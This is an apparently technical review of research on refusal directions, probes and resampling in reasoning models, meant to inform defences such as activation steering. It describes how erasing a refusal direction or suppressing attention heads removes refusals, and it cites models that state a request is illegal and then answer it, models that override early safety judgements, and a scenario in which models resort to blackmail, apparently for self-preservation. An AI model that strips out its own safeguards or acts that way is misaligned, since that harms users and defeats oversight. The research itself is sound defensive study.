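# Steering Refusal and Safety Directions During the Thinking Phase of Reasoning Models

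## How reasoning models refuse and what steering does

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are examples with publicly downloadable weights. Like ordinary chat models, reasoning models usually refuse harmful requests but sometimes fail to, especially when a user words the request as a jailbreak, a prompt built to get past the refusal. One proposed defence is activation steering, which adds a vector to the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing its weights.

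For a reasoning model, the defence would mean adding a refusal or harmfulness vector while the model thinks, to try to turn its reasoning toward a safe answer. Much of the published evidence doesn't test this directly, because researchers have often steered models away from refusal to learn how it works, and many have steered the prompt along with the thinking. A result is relevant to the defence only to the extent that researchers added one of these vectors to the thinking tokens.

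### Where a refusal could form

A chat model with no thinking phase starts answering as soon as it has read the prompt. Its first words are already "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure", so whatever determines whether it refuses has to happen by then. A reasoning model first writes a thinking trace, between an opening and a closing marker, and then writes the answer. It generates both one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it.

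This order leaves three places where a refusal could form, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). The model could determine the outcome in the prompt pass (the computation over the user's prompt before the first new token), during the thinking trace, or at the change from thinking to answering. In the last case, a trace that favors helping could still be followed by a refusal, or the reverse.

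These possibilities have different implications for a defender. If the prompt pass fixes the outcome, a vector added during thinking has to overturn it. If the outcome takes shape in the trace, the thinking phase is the natural target. If the outcome depends entirely on the switch from thinking to answering, steering hundreds of thinking tokens risks damaging the model's reasoning when steering a single token might have the same effect. A model could also combine these patterns, leaning toward one outcome after the prompt and then becoming more committed to it or changing course as it writes.

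### Activations and template tokens

A language model is a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that researchers steer. At each layer, each token is represented by a list of several thousand numbers called the activation. Each layer adds its own contribution to the activation and passes the sum to the next layer. Part of that contribution depends on the activations of earlier tokens, which is how the content of the prompt reaches the trace and the content of the trace reaches the answer. This also means that a steering vector added at one token can influence every later token without further steering, so its position matters a lot.

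Software wraps the user's text in a template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn starts. Researchers are interested in the template tokens after the instruction because the model has by then processed the whole request but generated nothing. The last of these is the end-of-instruction token. Reasoning models have a similar point at the end-of-thinking token, which sits between the reasoning trace and the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from both tokens in *Beyond a Single Direction*.

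### Finding a direction and adding it

The standard way to find a refusal direction is to subtract one average from another. Researchers run the model on requests that it refuses and on requests that it answers, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and compute

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered).

To steer, they add a multiple of r to an activation h:

h' = h + αr.

The multiplier α is the steering strength. A positive α moves the activation toward the refused requests, and a negative α moves it toward the answered ones.

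Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two refused requests have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6). Two answered requests have (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is r = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. A new, harmless request has activation h = (2, 1). The table shows h after steering, with its position along r in the last column. The average position along r is 7.8 for the refused requests and 2.8 for the answered ones.

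| α | h' = h + α(3, 4) | Position along r |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, −3) | −3 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 7 |
| 3 | (11, 13) | 17 |

At α = 1, steering moves the harmless request among the refused ones. At α = 3, it moves the request to 17, far beyond the two refused examples at 6.4 and 9.2. The later layers then receive an input unlike anything they normally handle, so there is no particular reason to expect them to produce sensible text.

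The effect of a given α depends on the length of the direction and on the model. Many researchers first shrink the direction to length 1, here (0.6, 0.8), after which α = 5 does what α = 1 did before. Even then, the useful range of α differs from model to model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 100 to induce refusals in a Gemma model but only 2.5 in a Llama model, presumably because the models' activations differ in size.

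### One direction in chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the method well known with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidate vectors, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts while disturbing other behaviour least. Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a steered Gemma model declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

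In this second experiment, they added the vector at one layer but at all token positions. This is convenient in a chat model, but in a reasoning model it would steer the prompt, the trace and the answer together, so if it worked, it would be unclear which of them mattered.

In later work on chat models, the 2024 result has held up for safety refusals but not for every kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang,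 Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of up to five directions in two chat models. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, but even five did not reliably control the refusals of a model instructed to turn down every request. In reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found control by a single direction less reliable.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Arditi and colleagues derived a vector by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so the vector could represent either refusal or harm, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledged.

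Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for a harmful request that the model went on to answer were still close to those for other harmful requests. At the end-of-instruction token, a few template tokens later, they were close to those for requests that the model answers. Activations therefore group requests by harmfulness at the first token and by whether the model will refuse at the second. Taking the difference in means at each token gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

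Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the normal reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged.

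The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence, because it is hard to explain unless the vector changes how the model interprets the request. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction may simply make negative words more likely. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a plainly harmful request, adding the refusal direction also produces "No", which is the wrong answer there. When a reader of their forum post asked what "refusal" meant in this test, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens directly.

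Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the separation in five model families, but not at every depth. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are similar in the middle layers and diverge in the late ones, so at a middle layer it may matter little which one a defender uses. They also took directions from the first 32 tokens of the models' responses. Activations there reflected harmful content as the model wrote it, even when a disguised prompt had not looked harmful beforehand. These were chat models writing answers, and thinking tokens could behave differently, but the finding makes it plausible that a signal of harm is available in the middle of generation.

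There is a case for steering with either direction. The refusal direction acts directly on the output, and Zhao and colleagues found it more consistent across risk categories than the harmfulness direction, so a single vector may cover more kinds of request. But steering with it may not change whether the model judges a request harmful. This hardly matters in a chat model, because an opening "Sorry" largely determines the rest of the response. A reasoning model has a whole trace to write, and if it still judges the request harmless, it might reason its way back to helping. The harmfulness direction targets that judgement and could work through the reasoning.

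Harmfulness activations can also be used to detect unsafe requests. Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues, classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls in. It correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. A defender could use such a detector as a gate that switches steering on only when the current activation looks unsafe. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower only the refusal signal, some lower only the harmfulness signal, and some lower both.

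### Counting refusals

Two rates describe how a defence performs. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Neither rate is much use on its own, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, commonly from XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals. Neither rate shows whether the text is coherent. If steering turns the answer into gibberish, the attack has failed and the defence looks good, so Wang and colleagues count steering as successful only when the reply is also coherent.

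Both rates depend on what counts as a refusal. A simple method is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues scored their chat models this way, and noted that it detects memorised refusals well but does not show whether a reply is coherent or harmful. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 of a reasoning model's responses to harmful instructions by hand and compared phrase matching with a guard model, a language model trained to flag unsafe content. They found that phrase matching missed most refusals.

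| Method | Refusals recognised | Non-refusals recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 36% | 100% | 68% |
| Guard model | 84% | 88% | 86% |

The percentages imply 25 refusals and 25 non-refusals. Phrase matching caught 9 of the refusals, and the guard model caught 21. With a sample this small, the exact rates could easily shift by ten points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

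Phrase matching misses refusals because models can avoid helping in many ways. For example, *Refusal Steering* (2025) documents Chinese models changing the subject or leaving information out on political topics. One remedy is to train a judge model to recognise refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge fine-tuned on human judgements of refusal to score the responses of 32 models.

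Scoring errors as large as those in the table can hide the effect of a defence. If a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful prompts, its true attack success rate is 50%. At the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured, phrase matching would give a rate of 82%. The guard model would give 52%, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the tested model refused 90 of the 100 prompts, the errors would not cancel, and the guard model would give about 23% when the true rate is 10%.

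If the refusal direction works by eliciting stock refusal words, steering also biases phrase matching, which will detect steered refusals more readily than unsteered ones and make the defence look better than it is.

A yes-or-no score also hides partial help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models research prompts about proteins from dangerous organisms, and 9 of 18 models hedged but still helped. With reasoning models, researchers must also choose which text to score. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave their scoring model only the prompt and the final answer, and *Refusal Steering* also left the thinking out of its judge's input. A response whose thinking is full of harmful detail therefore counts as a refusal if the final answer declines. This is reasonable if the user never sees the thinking, but much less so if the developer displays it.

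## What probing shows about where refusal is decided

Several groups have used probes to find out whether a refusal forms in the prompt pass, in the thinking trace or at the change to answering. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from activations, in this case whether the model will refuse. The usual kind multiplies an activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a probability:

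P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights form a direction in activation space, so a probe is a close relative of the refusal direction. The difference is that a probe only reads activations and leaves the model's computation alone.

### The first thinking token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, probed four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe can only learn to predict refusals if the model refuses some prompts and answers others. These models comply with only 3% to 12% of harmful requests on an easy benchmark such as AdvBench, so Ri and colleagues used 2,500 harder ones, of which 2,000 were jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 were expert-written prompts about national security and public safety from FORTRESS. They added 6,750 harmless prompts from five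 collections that test for over-refusal. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts and GPT-OSS-20B with 27%.

Each model answered each prompt once. Four guard models then judged only the final answer, not the thinking, and Ri and colleagues labelled it a refusal if at least three of them classified it as one, and compliance otherwise. The probe predicted this label from the final-layer activation at the first token of the thinking trace. They trained it on four fifths of the prompts and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until every prompt had been tested.

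The two reported scores are AUROC and balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refused prompt than to a randomly chosen answered one. Suppose two refused prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two answered prompts score 0.7 and 0.2. The refused prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of refusals and the share of compliances that the probe labels correctly. Qwen3-8B complies with most of the prompts, so a probe that always predicted compliance would usually be right, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

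At the first thinking token, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, depending on the model. Ri and colleagues report slightly higher figures in their ICML abstract, at least 0.85 and about 90%. When harmful and harmless prompts were pooled, the AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97, so the lower range probably comes from scoring the two sets separately. As a control, they trained a second probe on the first word of the trace instead of its activation. It did little better than chance, with a pooled AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60.

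The probe seems to detect more than whether a prompt is harmful. Given these models' refusal rates, a classifier that predicted refusal for exactly the harmful prompts would have a balanced accuracy of only about 55% to 65%. The probe does much better, so it must pick up something about how the model treats the individual prompt. It could still be detecting how harmful the prompt appears, since a good jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless and an over-refusal test makes a harmless one look harmful.

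The control is also fairly weak. It shows that the first word doesn't predict the outcome, which is unsurprising if most traces open with the same few words, but it doesn't show how well the prompt's wording predicts it. Even an excellent prediction doesn't mean that the outcome is fixed. If a model refuses one kind of request 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time, a probe that distinguishes the two kinds will be right 90% of the time, but the thinking could still account for every exception. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts may be unambiguous.

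They also trained separate probes at 20 evenly spaced positions from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. In all four models, the probes predicted the outcome poorly at most positions and much better near the end. Some of this improvement is inevitable, since a token halfway through a request carries no information about the second half. But the late rise also fits what Zhao and colleagues found in chat models, where activations group requests by whether the model will refuse, but only at the template tokens after the instruction. This evidence suggests that a reasoning model already leans strongly toward one outcome before it writes any reasoning.

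### The U-shaped curve

To follow the signal through the thinking trace, Ri and colleagues used a measure called the Fisher ratio. It compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them:

J = (distance between the group means)² / (variance of group 1 + variance of group 2).

Suppose each activation is a single number. Two refused prompts have the values 4 and 6, and two answered prompts have 1 and 3. The means are 5 and 2, and each group has a variance of 1, so J = 9/2 = 4.5. If the refused prompts instead had the values 2 and 8, and the answered ones −1 and 5, the means would be the same, but each variance would be 9 and J would fall to 9/18 = 0.5.

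They computed J at 100 evenly spaced points in each trace to compare traces of different lengths. In all four models, J was high at the first thinking token, fell through the middle of the trace, and rose again toward the end, a U shape they call the refusal valley. Five more models showed the same shape, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on its reasoning traces.

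As the toy example shows, J could fall even if the refused and answered groups stayed just as far apart, so the valley doesn't establish that the refusal signal fades and comes back. Halfway through, one trace may be restating the request while another lists steps or weighs a policy, and this variety increases the spread whatever happens to the refusal signal. There is much less variety at the first token because the model has written nothing yet.

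Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, got a different result with a probe applied along the trace. They trained it on harmful prompts only, using the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence. Their models were chat models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, without further safety training. They scored the probe by F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the refusals and raises few false alarms. On a 7-billion-parameter model, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any thinking to between 75 and 80 at the end, with no dip in the middle. Guessing would score 27. One possible reason for the lack of a dip is that the ends of sentences resemble each other more than arbitrary tokens do, so their activations would vary less. The prompts, models and scores also differ from those of Ri and colleagues, which makes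 the comparison loose, but the result does suggest that the outcome can still be predicted from activations in the middle of the trace.

Chan and colleagues also compared the probe with monitors that read the written reasoning. With 500-token traces from the same model, the probe had an F1 of 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the text. The text could make the final response seem either safer or more harmful than it was. In one trace, the model called a request illegal, wrote that it should not respond, and then gave the instructions. Activations therefore look like a better trigger for a gate than the text.

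### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) described a curve that seems to contradict the U shape. Their probe was also a linear classifier on final-layer activations, but they trained it at the other end of the trace, on the last token of the template that closes the thinking phase. The refusal examples were AdvBench requests that the model had turned down, identified by stock phrases in the first 32 tokens of the answer. The non-refusal examples were ordinary harmless prompts with normal answers. The probe classified over 95% of the validation examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of thinking and called its output the refusal score.

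On harmful prompts, the score rose gradually during thinking and then levelled off. In poorly aligned models, including the versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, it then dropped abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer, a pattern called the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the score was about as high as in well-aligned models of the same family. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short and forced an answer, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

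Yin and colleagues traced the cliff to attention heads, the components of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Models of this size have roughly 800 to 1,000 of them. For each head, the researchers took its output at the cliff, set the other heads in the layer to zero, and fed the result to the probe. Most heads had little effect on the score, but a few lowered it sharply, which the researchers named refusal suppression heads. Switching off 3% of the heads, perhaps 25 to 30, brought the attack success rate below 10%.

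This intervention pushes the model toward refusal and is better evidence than the curve alone. But the method scales down a head's output at every token, so it can't show that the effect comes from the closing tokens. Yin and colleagues also measured success on harmful prompts, which leaves open whether the altered models refused harmless requests too. They warn that switching off many heads can make the generated text collapse, and that intervening without side effects is hard because a single activation serves several tasks.

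They therefore propose to repair this with a training method, Cliff-as-a-Judge. For each training example, they subtract the refusal score at the end of thinking from its highest value during thinking, then fine-tune the model only on the examples with the largest drop. They kept 700 of the 40,000 examples in WildJailbreak's training set. The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for the 8B and 7B distilled models.

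| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench (8B / 7B) | WildJailbreak (8B / 7B) | MMLU-Pro (8B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Full set | 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| Chosen by a language model | 5,600 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Largest cliff | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

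Training on 700 examples gave most of the safety benefit of the full set and lowered the MMLU-Pro score by about a point or less. It is less clear how much of this is due to the cliff, because the published results table doesn't include a random set of 700 examples, which would settle the question. Small safety datasets often work well however the examples are chosen, so I would not treat the repair as strong support for the mechanism.

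### Why the curves differ

Both groups probed the final layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the disagreement. The choice of models explains only part of it. Well-aligned models lack the cliff, but Yin and colleagues found a high plateau in the Llama-8B distillation of DeepSeek-R1, while Ri and colleagues found a valley in the same model.

The choice of which prompts to compare matters more. Yin and colleagues trained their probe to separate refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, so it could be detecting either harm or refusal, as could the direction of Arditi and colleagues. In the middle of a trace, the probe may mostly detect a harmful topic and so give a high score whether or not the model goes on to refuse. The Fisher ratio instead measures the gap between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. Any signal common to both groups, such as recognition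 of harm, does not contribute to that gap.

On this reading, both curves can be accurate for the same model. Suppose that halfway through thinking, every harmful prompt has a refusal score of 0.9. At the end, the prompts the model will refuse still score 0.9, while those it will answer have fallen to 0.2. If the model answers most of the prompts, the average score shows a plateau and then a cliff. The gap between the two groups grows from zero at the halfway point to 0.7 at the end, which gives the right-hand side of the U. An easy test of this explanation would be to run the probe from the cliff experiment separately on harmful prompts the model refuses and those it answers, and see whether the plateau is the same for both.

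Some independent evidence supports this. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) turns the internal states of a medical language model into short readable "thoughts". While the model was reading the request, a safety concern appeared in 11 of 14 requests that it later refused and in none of 20 harmless ones. The concern also appeared in six harmful requests that the model went on to answer. An explicit refusal was largely absent until the model began to generate, and in those six cases it never formed. The samples are small, but in them the concern arose earlier than the refusal. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reasoning models, which often recognise harmful intent at first but override that judgement later in their reasoning.

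A third curve fits less neatly. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived refusal vectors from ordinary chat models and projected the activations of their distilled reasoning counterparts onto those vectors. While the models read harmful prompts, the projections for the two kinds of model stayed fairly close. At the first generated token, the reasoning models' projections dropped sharply toward non-refusal, while the chat models' did not. The drop ranged from 20% of the typical projection in the Qwen-7B pair to 189% in the Llama-8B pair.

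In the same distilled models, one refusal score climbs to a plateau during thinking and another falls as soon as thinking begins. A plausible reason is that vectors from a chat model are closely tied to producing the words "I'm sorry", which reasoning models, unlike chat models, are almost never about to write at that point. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the reasoning models' last layers strongly favour "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word, even when the model eventually refuses. The drop may therefore reflect how traces begin as much as a loss of safety. They also saw the drop on harmless prompts in the 8B model.

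| Source | What the curve tracks | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Gap between refused and answered prompts, relative to spread | High, low, high again |
| Chan and colleagues | How well a probe predicts refusal of harmful prompts | Steady rise |
| Yin and colleagues | Average score of a probe that mixes harm and refusal | Rise, plateau, sudden drop at the end |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Average position along a chat model's refusal vectors | Sudden drop at the first generated token |

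### Which tokens to steer

Based on the first-token probe, a defender would steer at the end of the prompt or the start of thinking, because the model already leans toward refusing or complying, the whole trace is still to come, and Ri and colleagues found that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. The cliff is a reason to leave the reasoning alone and add the vector at the few tokens that close the thinking phase, where a refusal signal seems to get lost. By then, however, the trace may already contain the harmful material, and the vector would have to counteract a finished plan to help.

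Neither curve supports steering every thinking token. The valley is a weak reason to avoid taking a direction from the middle of the trace. When the gap between the groups is small relative to their spread, the difference between their averages is a noisy estimate, and adding it may mostly add noise.

All of this assumes that a signal that can be read at a token can also be changed there, but probes don't establish that. As *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes, a probe tests whether information is represented, not whether the model uses it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) treats probe results as evidence only about timing unless a successful intervention supports them.

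The problem is worse for these probes because most of them read the final layer. Attention heads read the input to their own layer, so only the step that picks the next word uses the final layer's output. A vector added there could influence the reasoning only by changing that word and, through it, the rest of the text. A defender would have to find a corresponding signal in an earlier layer and show that it has an effect.

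Yang, Yu and colleagues intervened at the start of thinking. They steered the models toward refusal by adding their refusal vectors only at the first generated token, with a small network setting the strength at each layer. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 15% in the 7B model and from 37% to 7% in the 8B model. Steering one token can therefore change the outcome of a whole response, which is the best support so far for acting early. They didn't compare this with adding the same vectors at the closing tokens, and a test on harmful requests can't measure over-refusal.

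The nearest evidence on steering at the closing tokens is less encouraging. Yang, Meier and colleagues steered a distilled model away from refusal, whereas a defence would steer toward it. They changed the outcome far less often when they held the written reasoning fixed than when the model rewrote it under steering. If the same holds for steering toward refusal, much of the written reasoning will counteract a vector added after the trace is complete.

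## What resampling shows about the role of the written reasoning

A probe can predict an outcome without showing what produces it. Researchers use resampling to test whether the written reasoning affects the outcome. They keep some or all of a thinking trace, let the model continue from that point many times, and measure how much the outcome still varies. If five of ten continuations end in refusal, the outcome is still undecided at that point, but if all ten do, something before that point has determined it.

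Resampling works because generation is partly random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one, so the same prompt leads to a different trace each time. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so if one run ends in refusal and another in compliance, the difference must come from the tokens drawn.

### Fixing the whole trace

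Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled four models: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, and the versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. They took 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks. For this test they added 500 more borderline prompts, because some models, GPT-OSS-20B in particular, refused so many of the originals. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt.

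A judge model scored each answer's compliance from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the standard deviation of scores across all answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across answers that share a trace.

They illustrate the comparison with a prompt that has two traces. Every answer after trace A scores 0 and every answer after trace B scores 1, so the standard deviation within each trace is 0. When the answers are pooled, the mean is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible. The choice of trace explains all the variation. If it explained none, both traces would lead to a similar mix of 0s and 1s, and the standard deviation within each would also be close to 0.5.

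The table shows the averages over all prompts.

| Model | Prompt fixed | Prompt and trace fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of each reduction is an artefact of having only five answers per trace. Suppose 24 of a prompt's 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1. The pooled standard deviation is 0.196. The standard deviation within a trace is 0 for four of the traces and 0.4 for the fifth, which averages to 0.08. That is a reduction of 59%, even though a single odd answer is no evidence that the trace influences the answers. The averages for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but the 93% reduction for GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

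Individual prompts give stronger evidence that the trace influences the answer. On one prompt, the Llama-8B distillation complied in all ten answers after each of two traces and refused in all ten after each of the other three. This pattern would be very unlikely if the trace had no influence.

Any variation that remains once the trace is complete must arise in the answer. GPT-OSS-20B has almost none. The distilled models have more, though some of it may reflect how detailed the harmful answers are, since the score also measures detail.

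### The first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025) to locate the influence within the trace. That paper found that planning and backtracking sentences matter most in ordinary reasoning problems. Yamaguchi and colleagues started from the prompt alone, then added the first sentence of a trace, then the second, and so on. From each point, the model wrote the rest of the trace and an answer ten times.

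They did this only on prompts where the trace makes the most difference. The standard deviation had to be at least 0.43 across all of a prompt's answers and at most 0.03 within a trace. For a yes-or-no outcome, a standard deviation of at least 0.43 means the model refuses between about a quarter and three quarters of the time. They sampled 32 such prompts for each of two models, the Llama-8B distillation and GPT-OSS-20B.

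In the Llama-8B distillation, the variation dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually as the reasoning went on.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave the distilled model various opening sentences from its own traces and sampled 15 completions from each. Openings that restated the same request in slightly different words could lead to consistent refusal or consistent compliance. The effect isn't universal, even on these hand-picked prompts. Of the 28 openings with published results, drawn from six prompts, 16 had an average score below 0.1 or of at least 0.9, and the other 12 scored in between.

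The same openings had broadly similar effects on the Qwen-7B distillation. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned links between openings and outcomes from DeepSeek-R1 during distillation. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety policies. This difference in training could explain why its outcomes settle later, but it is also larger, and comparing two models isn't enough to separate the effects of size and training.

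Settling on an outcome in the first sentence is unusual compared with other tasks. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured how the probability of the final answer changes over the trace in three model families and four ordinary reasoning tasks. Models typically committed to an answer after one pivotal step. Stopping there shortened the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, so much useful reasoning often came before that step.

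### After the first fifth of the trace

Ri and colleagues used resampling on the four models they had probed, and concluded that thinking does little to change the outcome. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of those answers are refusals, the continuation variance is

V = 4q(1 − q),

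which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With one dissenting answer in eight, V = 4 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.44. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further after that. An average of 0.2 is what would result if slightly under half of the cut traces had one dissenter and the rest had none.

Reasoning can affect a model's answer even when all the resampled answers agree, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out. For example, a model might need written working to multiply 17 by 23 and still get the right answer every time. Removing the thinking is a better test. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labelled the prompt by the majority outcome in each condition. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless.

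Thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and it tended to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, so the changes that did occur were not improvements overall. Forcing the models to keep thinking past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

Ri and colleagues also looked for places where a trace appears to switch between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Three frontier models labelled every sentence in four traces for each of 500 prompts as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched from one leaning to the other at least once. To measure the effect of a switch, Ri and colleagues cut the trace before and after it and sampled 100 answers from each cut.

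Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. With 100 answers per cut, a standard test would detect a shift of about 14 percentage points from an even split, so it probably didn't miss large effects. About three quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. A safety concern may therefore appear in a trace, or disappear from it, without affecting the answer.

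When a switch had a significant effect, the effect was nearly always in the direction of the new leaning. Such switches occurred about once every 5 to 11 traces and made up roughly 8% of all switches in Qwen3-8B and 28% in GPT-OSS-20B. The figure for GPT-OSS-20B fits the gradual settling that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in that model.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar gap between what is written in a trace and what affects the outcome. They studied a scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model committed blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had more.

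### How far the choice of prompts explains the disagreement

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the trace influences refusal, while Ri and colleagues conclude that it mostly rationalises an outcome already evident at the start. Much of the difference comes from the prompts. Ri and colleagues pooled thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, whether their outcomes were open or settled. The sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts with open outcomes, which are rare in some models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of the outcome averages 0.045 across prompts, so at most about a tenth of them can reach the threshold of 0.43.

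The two measures can be put on the same scale, because a standard deviation of s corresponds to a continuation variance of 4s². Since s is never more than 0.5, 4s² is never more than 2s, so the average continuation variance is at most twice the average standard deviation. This gives the following upper limits for the prompts of Yamaguchi and colleagues before any of the trace is fixed.

| Model | Highest possible average continuation variance |
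|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 |

For Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models in both studies, the limits are about as low as the values Ri and colleagues measured after a fifth of the trace. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring differ, but it suggests that on a broad set of prompts there is little variation for the thinking to remove. Ri and colleagues didn't report the continuation variance for the prompt alone, which would show how much the first fifth of the trace contributes.

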